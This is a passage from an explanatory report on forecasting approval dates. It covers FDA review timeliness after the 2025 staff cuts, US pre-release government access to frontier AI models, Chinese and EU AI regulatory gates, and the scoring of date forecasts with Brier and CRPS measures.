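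Some missed deadlines soon seemed to confirm this worry. Fierce Pharma's *FDA misses another approval decision target date* reported that the FDA had missed its goal dates for Novavax's Covid vaccine, a Stealth BioTherapeutics drug for a very rare disease and a new use of GSK's drug Nucala. In June, KalVista Pharmaceuticals said the agency would miss its goal date for the company's drug because of "heavy workload and limited resources". Axios' *DOGE cuts cause FDA to delay decision on hereditary disease drug* (2025) reported that this appeared to be the first review extended because of the staff cuts.

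Older research pointed to a much bigger slowdown. In one of Carpenter's staffing models, 100 more staff were associated with 9% shorter reviews. The FDA's drug centre lost 746 people and gained six between July and September 2025. If losing 100 staff reversed that 9% reduction, the net loss of 740 would make reviews about twice as long.

### Nearly all on time, or one in nine late

The FDA met nearly all its commitments for the 53 novel drugs and biological products approved in 2025, according to an analysis by the news outlet Endpoints, reported in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Only two reviews took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, and the agency had extended both to assess new data. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Novel Drug Approvals 2026* gives a similar result for the drug centre alone, with 44 of 46 approvals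 (96%) on time.

The investment bank RBC Capital Markets reached a gloomier conclusion in October 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* and EMARKETER's *Prescription drug rejections and review delays rose as FDA approvals slipped* give its figures:

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 73% | 87% |
| Refused | 15% | 10% |
| Goal date missed | 11% | 4% |

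Each column adds up to about 100%, so RBC seems to have counted every decision due in the quarter. Endpoints counted only drugs the FDA had approved by the end of the year, which excludes any that missed a goal date and were still waiting.

A hypothetical year shows how both findings can be right. Suppose the FDA has 25 decisions due each quarter. It misses three dates in the third quarter (12%) and one in each of the others (4%), or six in the year. Of the 94 decisions it makes on time, 79 are approvals and 15 are refusals. It also approves two of the six late applications by December. In a study of that year's approvals, 79 of 81 (98%) would be on time, even though the FDA missed dates three times as often in the third quarter as in each of the others.

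RBC later found that only 78% of approvals in the second half of 2025 were on time, against a usual 85–90%. This figure covers only approvals, so the missing refusals and pending cases can't explain it. It includes approvals of changes to existing drugs, which Endpoints left out. RBC may also define "on time" more strictly than the FDA, since even the usual 85–90% is below the agency's official rates, so the fall of at least seven points is more informative than the 78% itself.

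The rise in refusals is weaker evidence of a staffing problem. Manufacturing problems accounted for about 40% of complete response letters in 2025, up from 29% in 2024, and several recent letters involved a single Novo Nordisk plant in Indiana. A forecaster following several drugs made at one plant should expect them to be refused or approved together.

The 2025 approvals were also an early test of the cuts, because nearly all the standard reviews that ended that year had begun before the layoffs. A company that submitted a standard application for a new active ingredient in May 2025 would have had a goal date in May 2026.

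### The record into late 2026

The FDA's fiscal 2025 report to Congress on drug reviews covers results up to 30 September 2025. By then, the agency had acted on time on 120 of 125 original applications from fiscal 2024 (96%), not counting four still pending within their goal dates. It had acted on time on 39 of 40 from fiscal 2025, with another 98 pending.

Other figures in the same report look worse. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for 2024 but was meeting only eight of ten for 2025. Each shortfall came from one late application in a group where only six or seven had reached a result. For standard applications for new active ingredients and biological products, the agency had completed only four of 30 reviews. The agency warns that early results are less reliable for applications with long review times.

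FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* counts 59 approvals and 90 new applications between October 2025 and March 2026. The agency received 157 applications in all of fiscal 2025, so the remaining staff have no less to review. The report doesn't give the share of decisions made on time.

Device data through June 2026 show little change. The FDA still decided nearly all fiscal 2025 510(k)s within its 90-day goal and took no longer on average than before, even though many of these reviews took place after the layoffs. Reviewers also don't seem to have become more demanding with high-risk devices. The share of PMAs that received a major deficiency letter in the first cycle fell from 82% in 2024 to about 74%, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

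On-time rates don't show the three-month extensions for major amendments, because a decision by the new goal date counts as on time. Fierce Biotech's *Praxis faces FDA decision delay as analysts point finger at agency layoffs* reports that the FDA extended its review of a Praxis drug to 27 December 2026 because of a submission the company had described as minor analyses and reformatted data. Analysts at TD Cowen said many recent applications had received similar extensions. An extension can push approval past the date in a forecasting question just as a missed deadline can, so the forecast needs a separate probability for it.

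Staffing remains a risk. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, and a lawyer interviewed in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) did not expect the shortage to ease soon. Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that some analysts expect the agency to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term.

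The cuts seem to have caused some missed dates and extensions without lengthening the typical review. A deadline system might be expected to produce this pattern, because managers can move people to the reviews that are nearly due. The strain then appears in a few late cases and in work without a deadline.

### Vouchers that promised a decision in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers for drugs that served goals such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a review target of one to two months, compared with six or more under other priority programmes.

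The agency awarded 22 vouchers. The consumer group CSPI (2026) calculated the time from award to approval for the first seven approvals, and the FDA's list gives the dates of four later ones:

| Approved | Drugs | Average days from award | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 8 May 2026 | 7 | 102 | 3–189 |
| 1 July to 19 October 2026 | 4 | 277 | 210–347 |
| All | 11 | 166 | 3–347 |

Only two of the 22 drugs were approved within two months of the award. This doesn't prove that the FDA missed its target, because the review clock starts with a complete application, and some companies may not have filed when they got the voucher. The review of the drug approved three days after its award plainly took longer than three days. CSPI asked the FDA to publish the time from filing to decision for each drug.

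The 102-day average was too short to use as a forecast in May, because it came from an unfinished cohort.

Vouchers did speed up some reviews. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) cites a Reuters report that several drugs were approved at least eight months sooner. But at least nine of the 22 drugs with vouchers were already in another expedited or special programme, so the vouchers may not explain all of the time saved. A voucher also didn't guarantee approval, since the FDA refused Disc Medicine's bitopertin. According to news reports that CSPI cites, the dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still asked for more time. Other dermatology applications may have waited longer as a result.

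Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme. The health department disputes this and says the pilot is continuing. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, and career scientists again control the timetables for the nine drugs still in the programme. For those nine, a forecaster should start from the ordinary six- or ten-month goal and give a two-month review a much smaller probability.

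### The 2025 shutdown and reviewers' AI tools

RBC warned that the government shutdown of October and November 2025 could make delays worse. The FDA approved 34 drug applications in that quarter and 25 in the next, so approvals continued, though these counts don't show how many were late.

A shutdown mainly affects companies that have not filed yet. The FDA can keep spending fees it has already collected, but it can't accept new applications that require a fee. This may be why, by the end of June, the agency had decided fewer 510(k)s filed in fiscal 2026 than it had decided from fiscal 2025 at the same point a year earlier. If many companies had to wait until mid-November to file, the 2026 applications had been under review for less time. A forecast for a company planning to file in October should include some chance of a similar delay.

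The FDA also now uses AI-assisted tools in its reviews, according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* (2026). No published study seems to have measured their effect on review times. If the tools cut the radiology office's average of 78 FDA days by a fifth, the average total time would fall by about 16 days. But if they also found problems in another tenth of applications, and each of those went on hold for a typical 88 days, the average would rise again by about nine days. There might be no saving if reviewers continued to finish most cases just before day 90.

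### The device agreement proposed for 2028 to 2032

The current device fee agreement ends on 30 September 2027. The FDA released a draft of the next one in June 2026 and gave notice of a public meeting about it in July. The draft remains a proposal because Congress has to renew the fees. Congress last renewed them on 30 September 2022, the day before the new fiscal year. A forecast for a review that continues past September 2027 should therefore allow for a small chance that the fees lapse.

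Innolitics compares the draft with the current agreement. These are the changes most likely to affect a forecast:

| | Current agreement | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) within 90 FDA days | 95% | 95% |
| De Novo within 150 FDA days | 70% | 90% |
| Early meeting on a De Novo | None | Within 30 FDA days |
| Final De Novo decision after a company answers a "not grantable" letter | No goal | 75–90 calendar days |
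| Written answers to follow-up questions before filing | 70 days | 45 days |

The higher De Novo goal may change little, because the FDA already made 92% of its fiscal 2025 De Novo decisions within 150 FDA days. The early meeting might do more to shorten reviews, if it helps companies learn what evidence is missing before a long hold. The faster answers would save companies that have not filed yet up to 25 days per round of questions.

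The draft also commits the FDA to building expertise in generative and agentic AI, which could eventually make its requests to AI developers more predictable. For now, forecasters have little reason to shorten a 510(k) forecast because of the new agreement. The drug industry's proposed agreement for the same years puts more emphasis on completing reviews in the first cycle, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes for 2028-2032*. If that works, it would matter more than a small change in goal dates, because a second cycle adds so much time.

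### Building possible change into a forecast

Suppose a company files a 510(k) for AI radiology software in January 2027, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of a decision within 180 days.

The simplest adjustment is to give recent cases more weight:

w = 0.5^(age / half-life)

With a half-life of one year, a case from the latest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from two years earlier counts a quarter. The radiology office's average total times were 135, 142 and 150 days for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025. These weights give an average of 146 days, compared with 142 if each year counts equally.

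Weighting makes the sample less informative, so nine cases spread evenly over three years would be only about as informative as seven equally weighted ones. A weighted estimate also lags behind a steady trend, as the 146 days does here. The radiology office made 461 decisions on fiscal 2025 applications, which is enough for the forecaster to use that year alone.

The next step is to check whether newer applications are taking longer. Across all 510(k)s, the fiscal 2026 group averaged two days longer than the 2025 group had at the same age. But 41% of the 2026 applications had ended by that age, compared with 46% of the 2025 ones. The gap would probably be wider if both groups were compared at 41%, because the 2025 average was probably lower at that point.

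Comparing cohorts at equal age is misleading if one year's applications arrived later, as may have happened after the shutdown. Comparing them at equal completion can hide a slowdown, because a slower cohort still reaches 41%, but later. A forecaster with each application's filing and decision dates could avoid both problems by comparing the share decided within 90 days of filing, using only applications filed at least 90 days ago.

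The evidence for a slowdown is thin, but the forecaster can't rule one out. A mixture allows for both possibilities:

F(t) = (1 − p) × F(t) if nothing has changed + p × F(t) if reviews have changed

Suppose there is a 30% chance that every review now takes 20% longer. Both numbers are judgements. If reviews have slowed that much, the chance of a decision by day 180 equals the old chance by day 150. Interpolating between the radiology office's percentiles gives these results for applications that get a decision:

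| Days from filing | No change | 20% slower | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 39% | 28% | 36% |
| 180 | 64% | 53% | 61% |
| 240 | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| 300 | 100% | 89% | 97% |

The possible slowdown lowers the 180-day forecast by only three points, much less than news of a hold would. The mixture matters most for very long reviews. The fiscal 2025 data have no decisions after day 275, but the mixture gives a 3% chance of one after day 300, which could happen if the FDA started to miss its 90-day goal.

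### The risk of seeing a change that isn't there

Forecasters may be too quick to conclude that a process has changed. Journalists report missed deadlines but rarely ordinary decisions. With several goals, many review divisions and four quarters a year, some figure will always look alarming. Gibson Dunn's *Missed PDUFA Targets* notes that a handful of delays usually occur each year for reasons particular to the drug.

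For example, the strength of RBC's 11% as evidence depends on how many decisions were due. The news coverage doesn't give that number, so the table compares two possibilities. The third column is calculated with the FDA still missing 4% of dates. The fourth covers seven quarters, because RBC compared the third quarter with the six before it. In the last column, the forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the rate has risen from 4% to 11% and updates it using Bayes' rule.

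| Decisions due | Late | Chance of at least that many late | Chance of this in at least one of seven quarters | Probability that the rate has risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 9% | 49% | 46% |
| 60 | 7 | 1% | 7% | 84% |

One quarter this bad would be unremarkable with 27 decisions but hard to dismiss with 60. Even the last column is a little too high, because the 11% alternative comes from the same quarter used to test it.

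But waiting for proof also has a drawback. The FDA will publish its final drug results for fiscal 2025 only in the next annual report, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Dashboards*, so a forecaster who waits for them will have missed any change for more than a year. A known cause also justifies a higher starting probability, and the loss of hundreds of reviewers and support staff is a better reason to expect delays than a bad quarter with no explanation. Some changes need no statistical detection. When the FDA made its electronic template compulsory in October 2023, forecasters knew the date in advance and could have stopped relying on older acceptance rates at once.

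Averaging the two possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, makes the disagreement less important. If there is a 46% probability that the rate has risen, the chance of a missed goal date is 0.54 × 4% + 0.46 × 11%, or about 7%. If the probability is 84%, the chance is about 10%. For a single drug, forecasts can differ by at most seven percentage points, from 4% for someone certain that nothing has changed to 11% for someone certain that the rate has risen.

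## Gates with few past cases: advanced AI models and new legal regimes

The FDA has a long enough record that forecasters can debate whether it now misses 4% or 11% of its goal dates. For advanced general-purpose AI models in the United States, the public record consists of two waits, of 19 and 13 days, in the summer of 2026, and it is debatable whether either was the length of a review. China has registered hundreds of AI services but does not publish how long they waited. The European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems do not yet apply.

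### Pre-release access in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

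Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. It told Anthropic to get an export licence before providing its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide (Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026). The department first let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. By 1 July Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

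In late June, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began with a preview for around 20 companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

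As with medical devices, the length of each wait depends on which events start and end the clock:

| Case | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 12 June, export controls | 30 June, controls lifted | 18 |
| Anthropic's models | 12 June, export controls | 1 July, access restored | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, limited preview | 7 July, government approval reported | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, limited preview | 9 July, broad release | 13 |

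Officials finished the framework around the day the order required, but the White House decided not to publish it. People briefed on it told Axios that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026).

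An outsider therefore can't be sure whether a new model is covered or when the government first got access to it. The rules may also be changing again. In October the White House and some leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

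### Is it licensing?

The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. A writer at Just Security accepts this as written, and adds that courts would quickly block any permit requirement without a statutory basis. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also describes the order as rejecting an "FDA for AI", but points out that a mandatory system would need the classified benchmark.

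The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In its view, no single step created a licensing regime, but the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and OpenAI complied two weeks later. This view extends beyond the administration's opponents on the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, is by a writer who predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary preapproval, and who by 26 June considered the prediction correct.

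Both views can be right, because one is about the order's legal effect and the other is about how companies behave. The order created no permit requirement, but the Commerce Department relied on existing export-control powers, and OpenAI held back a broad release at the government's request. Company behaviour matters more for predicting a release date, so a forecaster should expect an American company to wait when officials ask.

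A company that delays a model at the government's request can still lawfully release it without approval, unlike the maker of a new drug. After a very long wait, such as six months, the company might lose patience and do so. A question about whether the government will "approve" the model could then resolve as no even though the model is already in use.

### Calculating a probability from one or two waits

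Even a single wait contains some information about the next one. The simplest method assumes a constant hazard λ, so that the chance of waiting longer than t days is exp(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so the forecaster averages over its possible values:

1. Before seeing any data, give each value of λ a weight proportional to 1/λ. This prior treats a typical wait of 10 to 20 days as being as likely as one of 100 to 200 days, so it favours no particular timescale.
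2. If n waits add up to T days, their likelihood is λⁿ × exp(−λT).
3. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives new weights, proportional to λⁿ⁻¹ × exp(−λT).
4. Averaging exp(−λt) with these weights gives the forecast:

P(wait > t) = (T / (T + t))ⁿ

Based only on the 19-day wait, the chance that the next one lasts more than 30 days is 19/49, or 39%. Assuming that waits average exactly 19 days gives 21%, which is too low because it ignores the uncertainty in estimating an average from one case. The formula's median is 19 days, but its 90th percentile is 171 days. Adding GPT-5.6's 13-day wait lowers the chance to (32/62)², or 27%, and the 90th percentile to 69 days.

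A wait that hasn't ended adds its days to T but doesn't count toward n. If a third model had already waited 40 days, T would be 72, n would still be 2, and the chance of a new wait lasting more than 30 days would rise to 50%.

The time a model has already waited is also evidence about how much longer it will wait. The forecaster doesn't know the hazard (the daily chance of a decision), and each day without a decision makes a low hazard more likely. Starting from the single 19-day case, the chance of waiting at least 30 more days rises from 39% at the start to 62% after 30 days without a decision.

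The choice of prior has a large effect. Giving every value of λ equal weight raises the exponent from n to n + 1, which lowers the 39% to 15%. That prior puts a lot of weight on very quick decisions, so 1/λ seems more sensible, but two observations aren't enough to prove it. The assumption of a constant hazard matters somewhat less. If the hazard rises steadily during the wait, as in a Weibull curve with k = 2, the single 19-day case gives 29%.

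### Did either wait measure a review?

The Anthropic episode looks more like a ban that ended through negotiation than a review. The public already had access to Fable 5, and the company hadn't applied for anything. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the action had not gone through an interagency review and did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the criticism that the system was arbitrary and acted only after release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that when the controls ended, it was not clear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. Reviewing a model that a company submits before launch could take much more or much less than 19 days.

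GPT-5.6 is the better precedent, because the government intervened before the broad release. But its 13 days probably leave out part of the review, because OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the preview began, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. Some of the time also went to the company's own work. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials in which OpenAI made many changes (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). Without a published review clock, outsiders can't separate the government's time from OpenAI's.

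These doubts change the forecast by more than most adjustments to an FDA forecast would:

| What the forecaster counts | Chance of a wait over 30 days |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 19 days only | 39% |
| GPT-5.6's 13 days only | 30% |
| Both | 27% |
| Both, if the GPT-5.6 review began two weeks before the preview | 37% |

### Why 30 days is not a maximum

The order doesn't make the framework's 30 days a firm limit on the whole process, so the chance of a longer wait isn't necessarily close to zero. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, and the public release can come later still. A model that spent 30 days with the government and then 13 with partners, as GPT-5.6 did, would reach the public after 43 days. The order also doesn't provide for automatic approval if officials haven't finished by day 30.

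Officials can also change the length of the review window. A draft from May set it at 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Both observed waits ended before the framework existed, so they are not evidence of how officials behave as day 30 approaches. If the framework works like the FDA's review goals, decisions may cluster just before that day, and the constant-hazard formula would get their timing wrong.

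A long review doesn't necessarily delay a launch, because it can run alongside the company's own final work. If a company planned a release to partners on 1 March 2027 and gave the government access on 30 January, a 30-day review would not delay the release. But officials have reportedly encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the one they will release, which leaves less time for this overlap. To forecast the release date, a forecaster therefore needs to know when government access begins as well as how long the review will take.

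### Do political decisions share a common rate?

The formula assumes past and future waits come from the same process. That is doubtful when, as Axios' *AI+ Government* put it, policy consists of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was in a legal fight with the Defense Department when the Commerce Department acted. A company's relations with the White House could affect its wait more than anything about its model.

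The two waits are not independent either, because they overlapped for several days and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in both. In the extreme case, treating them as one observation with an average of 16 days raises the chance of a wait of more than 30 days from 27% to 35%.

There are probably other waits the public can't see. Protect Democracy's lawyers wrote in September that new models were already going through the secret review. In May the Commerce Department had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Those tests might make a better reference class than the two disputes in June, but only if their start and end dates become public. Journalists are more likely to report a blocked launch than an uneventful test, so the reported waits may be longer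 than is typical.

A forecaster can allow for political trouble with a mixture, like the one for possible changes at the FDA. Suppose a new model has a one in four chance of becoming the subject of a dispute, and a dispute has an 80% chance of lasting more than 30 days. Without a dispute, the two-wait formula gives a 27% chance of a wait that long. The combined chance is 0.75 × 27% + 0.25 × 80%, or about 40%. The one in four and 80% figures are guesses, but writing them down lets another forecaster disagree with either one.

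### China's registration of generative AI

China's rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that registration has become licensing and that the government can veto any AI product its citizens might use.

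This gate has many past cases. The regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, but its lists, like the FDA's list of AI devices, omit failures and application dates. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect and more than five months after the company first presented it, but neither interval is a review time. The regulator is supposed to complete an algorithm filing within 30 working days of receiving full documents, but that limit doesn't cover the security assessment.

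Foreign companies face an additional political risk. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator was delaying AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba for iPhones in China, because of the trade dispute with the United States. Apple's wait had not ended at that time (it was right-censored), so a study limited to registered services would have missed it. The case is a reason not to use domestic companies' waits, even if someone collected them, to forecast the wait for an American product.

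### Dates set by law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk AI system. For most uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, the company carries out the assessment itself. No authority makes a decision, so there is no regulatory gate and no review time to forecast. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, as many medical devices do, unless the company fully applies the official technical standards. AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts, goes through that procedure.

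These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. These are the dates from which a system needs an assessment, not forecasts of when any system will pass one.

Suppose a biometric system will be ready in January 2028 and its assessment would then take six months. Under the current dates, sales would begin in July. If there is a 25% chance that the EU postpones the assessment requirement again, there is a 25% chance that sales begin in January and almost no chance that they begin between January and July. For a question about sales by the end of March, studying the politics of another postponement would therefore help much more than refining the six-month estimate.

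The date can also bring launches forward, because systems already on the market before it are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch in autumn 2027, which would produce a cluster of launches then.

Forecasters also need to estimate separately whether the deadlines legislators set for themselves and for agencies will hold. The American order's 60-day limit for designing the framework was accurate to within about a day, while the EU's original date for high-risk systems was off by 16 months. Neither result helps predict how long a reviewer will take with a particular product.

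### Asking experts or borrowing other records

With so few cases, a forecast has to rely mostly on other evidence. People close to the process may know whether a model is covered, which officials object to it and what changes they want. OpenAI wrote at the start of the GPT-5.6 preview that it expected general availability "in the coming weeks", and it released the model 13 days later. An outsider using only the 19-day case would have given a 41% chance of release within 13 days, so the company's statement was worth taking into account.

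But insiders have a reason to sound optimistic, and those who know the framework's details mostly can't discuss them. Outside experts rely largely on the same few news reports, so ten similar forecasts may contain little more information than one. Experts can also misjudge events even when they are right about the law. The Just Security argument that courts would stop a permit system was reasonable, but it was little help in forecasting what happened in June, when the department used export controls and lifted them itself 18 days later.

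Forecasters can ask experts for separate probabilities that the model is covered by the law, that officials object and that a dispute lasts more than a month. The experts should answer before seeing each other's numbers. The separate estimates show whether they disagree about the technology, the law or the politics, though the answers may still be wrong.

Treating the new system as an FDA for AI and borrowing data from drug and device reviews avoids some of these biases, but even a little borrowed data can outweigh the direct evidence. The radiology office's average total time for fiscal 2025 was 150 days. Adding that as one more case gives n = 3 and T = 182, and raises the estimated chance of a wait over 30 days from 27% to 63%. Nothing about GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 justifies such a large change. Much of a radiology review consists of applicant days, and a company with a new AI model has more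 reason to answer quickly because it could lose its lead over competitors during a delay.

National security reviews of foreign investments are closer in subject. The law allows 45 days for a first review and usually up to 45 more for an investigation, and a company can withdraw and file again if time runs out. The FDA's priority voucher programme is closer in being new and politically prominent. Few of its approvals came as quickly as the advertised target.

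How reviews behave around their official limits transfers better to new cases than how many days they take. For a closed American model that the government has asked a company to hold back, a reasonable starting estimate is about a one in three chance that the restriction lasts more than 30 days. The methods above give estimates from 15% to 63%, so one more wait with known start and end dates should change the estimate considerably.

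## How forecasts of approval dates are scored, and how they have done

Checking a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts, because events given a one in three chance should happen about a third of the time. If a forecaster gives a one in three chance that a government restriction will last more than 30 days, and it lasts 40, the forecast may still have been good. Statisticians have good ways to score forecasts, including forecasts of dates, but there is little to score for regulatory approvals. The public record consists mainly of some small betting markets, a worked example from an AI system, and target dates that companies and agencies gave without probabilities.

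### Calibration, sharpness and coverage

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 80 of every 100 events given an 80% chance occur. To measure this, an analyst can sort forecasts into groups by stated probability and compare each group's average probability with the share that came true. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) score AI forecasters by using ten such groups and averaging the gaps, with more weight for groups that contain more forecasts. A score of 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points.

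Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. The FDA cleared 84% of the 510(k)s it accepted in fiscal 2023, so someone who gave each of them an 84% chance would have been well calibrated without distinguishing strong applications from weak ones. A better forecaster might give some applications 95% and others 50%, and find that each group was cleared at about that rate. Those forecasts are sharper, meaning that they commit to probabilities nearer 0% or 100%, or to a narrower range of dates. Sharpness is only useful if the forecasts are also calibrated, because anyone can name a narrow range.

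Coverage is the equivalent of calibration for ranges of dates. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile of the forecast to the 90th, and 80% of decisions should fall inside such intervals. A forecaster could achieve this by giving a range as wide as tomorrow to 2100 eight times out of ten and a range almost certain to miss the other two times. To guard against this, the interval score that Chen and colleagues use adds the interval's width to a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten days for each day the decision falls outside the interval. An interval from day 80 to day 280 scores 200 if the decision comes inside it and 300 if the decision comes on day 290.

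### Scoring one forecast by hand

The Brier score is the usual measure for yes-or-no questions:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't help, because if the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Chen and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

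A date forecast gives a probability for every deadline, so it has a Brier score for every deadline too. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds them all up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − o(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecast chance of approval by day t, and o(t) is 0 until approval and 1 afterwards. The score is in days. If a forecaster names one date with certainty, the score is the number of days by which that date was wrong.

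Suppose a forecaster gives a device a 20% chance of clearance on day 90, 30% on day 150, 30% on day 210 and 20% on day 300. The FDA clears it on day 120:

| Days | Forecast chance of clearance so far | Cleared? | Squared error | Squared error × days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 90–120 | 20% | No | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 120–150 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 | 19.2 |
| 150–210 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 15.0 |
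| 210–300 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 3.6 |

The CRPS is the total of the last column, 39 days. A flat prediction of day 150 would have scored better, at 30 days. But if clearance had come on day 300, the flat prediction would have scored 150 days and the full forecast 75. If the forecaster's four probabilities are right, the full forecast will score 39 days on average and the flat prediction 60.

The same method can score the possible forecasts for UpDoc, the insulin app that the FDA cleared after 85 days. This table uses three of the starting points considered earlier, each with a log-normal curve and a standard deviation of 0.65 on the log scale:

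| Forecast based on | Median | 80% interval | Chance within 180 days | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical chemistry devices | 285 days | 124–656 | 24% | 0.58 | 143 days |
| Clinical chemistry pooled with all AI devices | 188 days | 82–432 | 47% | 0.28 | 70 days |
| All AI devices | 135 days | 59–311 | 67% | 0.11 | 34 days |

The broadest class did best here because the review was quick. Over many clinical chemistry devices, the order could easily be different.

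These three forecasts assume that clearance will come. If the FDA refuses an application, o(t) stays at 0 and the CRPS grows with each day counted, so the analyst has to fix an end date in advance. With a limit of one year, a refusal would give the forecast in the day-by-day example a score of 140 days. If the forecaster had multiplied every probability by 0.84 to allow for failure, the score would be 99 days.

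### Why finished questions favour optimists

Suppose a forecasting site asks about 100 devices on 1 January, and each question is whether the FDA will clear the device by 31 December. The true chance is 60% for each. A question closes as "yes" on the day of clearance but can close as "no" only at the end of the year. By 30 June the FDA has cleared 35 of the devices, so all 35 closed questions have the answer "yes". Here is how three forecasters would score, if each gave the same probability for every device:

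| Forecast | Average Brier score on 30 June, 35 questions | On 31 December, all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.39 |

In June the most overconfident forecaster ranks first and the accurate one ranks last, but by December the order has reversed. The June scores are skewed because they leave out the slow cases, as does an average review time from a young cohort.

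Closing a question as soon as the FDA refuses the product reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the questions still open would be about slow reviews, which fail more often than quick ones.

The simplest remedy is to ask whether approval will come by a fixed deadline and wait until that deadline to score any of the forecasts. An analyst would then score every question with a June deadline together, including those that closed as "yes" in February. Forecasters are also easy to compare this way, since they all answer the same questions.

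A censored likelihood makes it possible to score forecasts while some devices are still pending. For a device that the FDA has cleared, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to that clearance date. For a pending device, it is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to clearance taking at least as long as the review has lasted so far. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

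For example, take the earlier forecast of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, and a more optimistic one that gives 60% to day 90, 30% to day 150 and 10% to day 210. The FDA clears one device on day 90, and another is still pending on day 200:

| | Cleared on day 90 | Pending on day 200 | Total |
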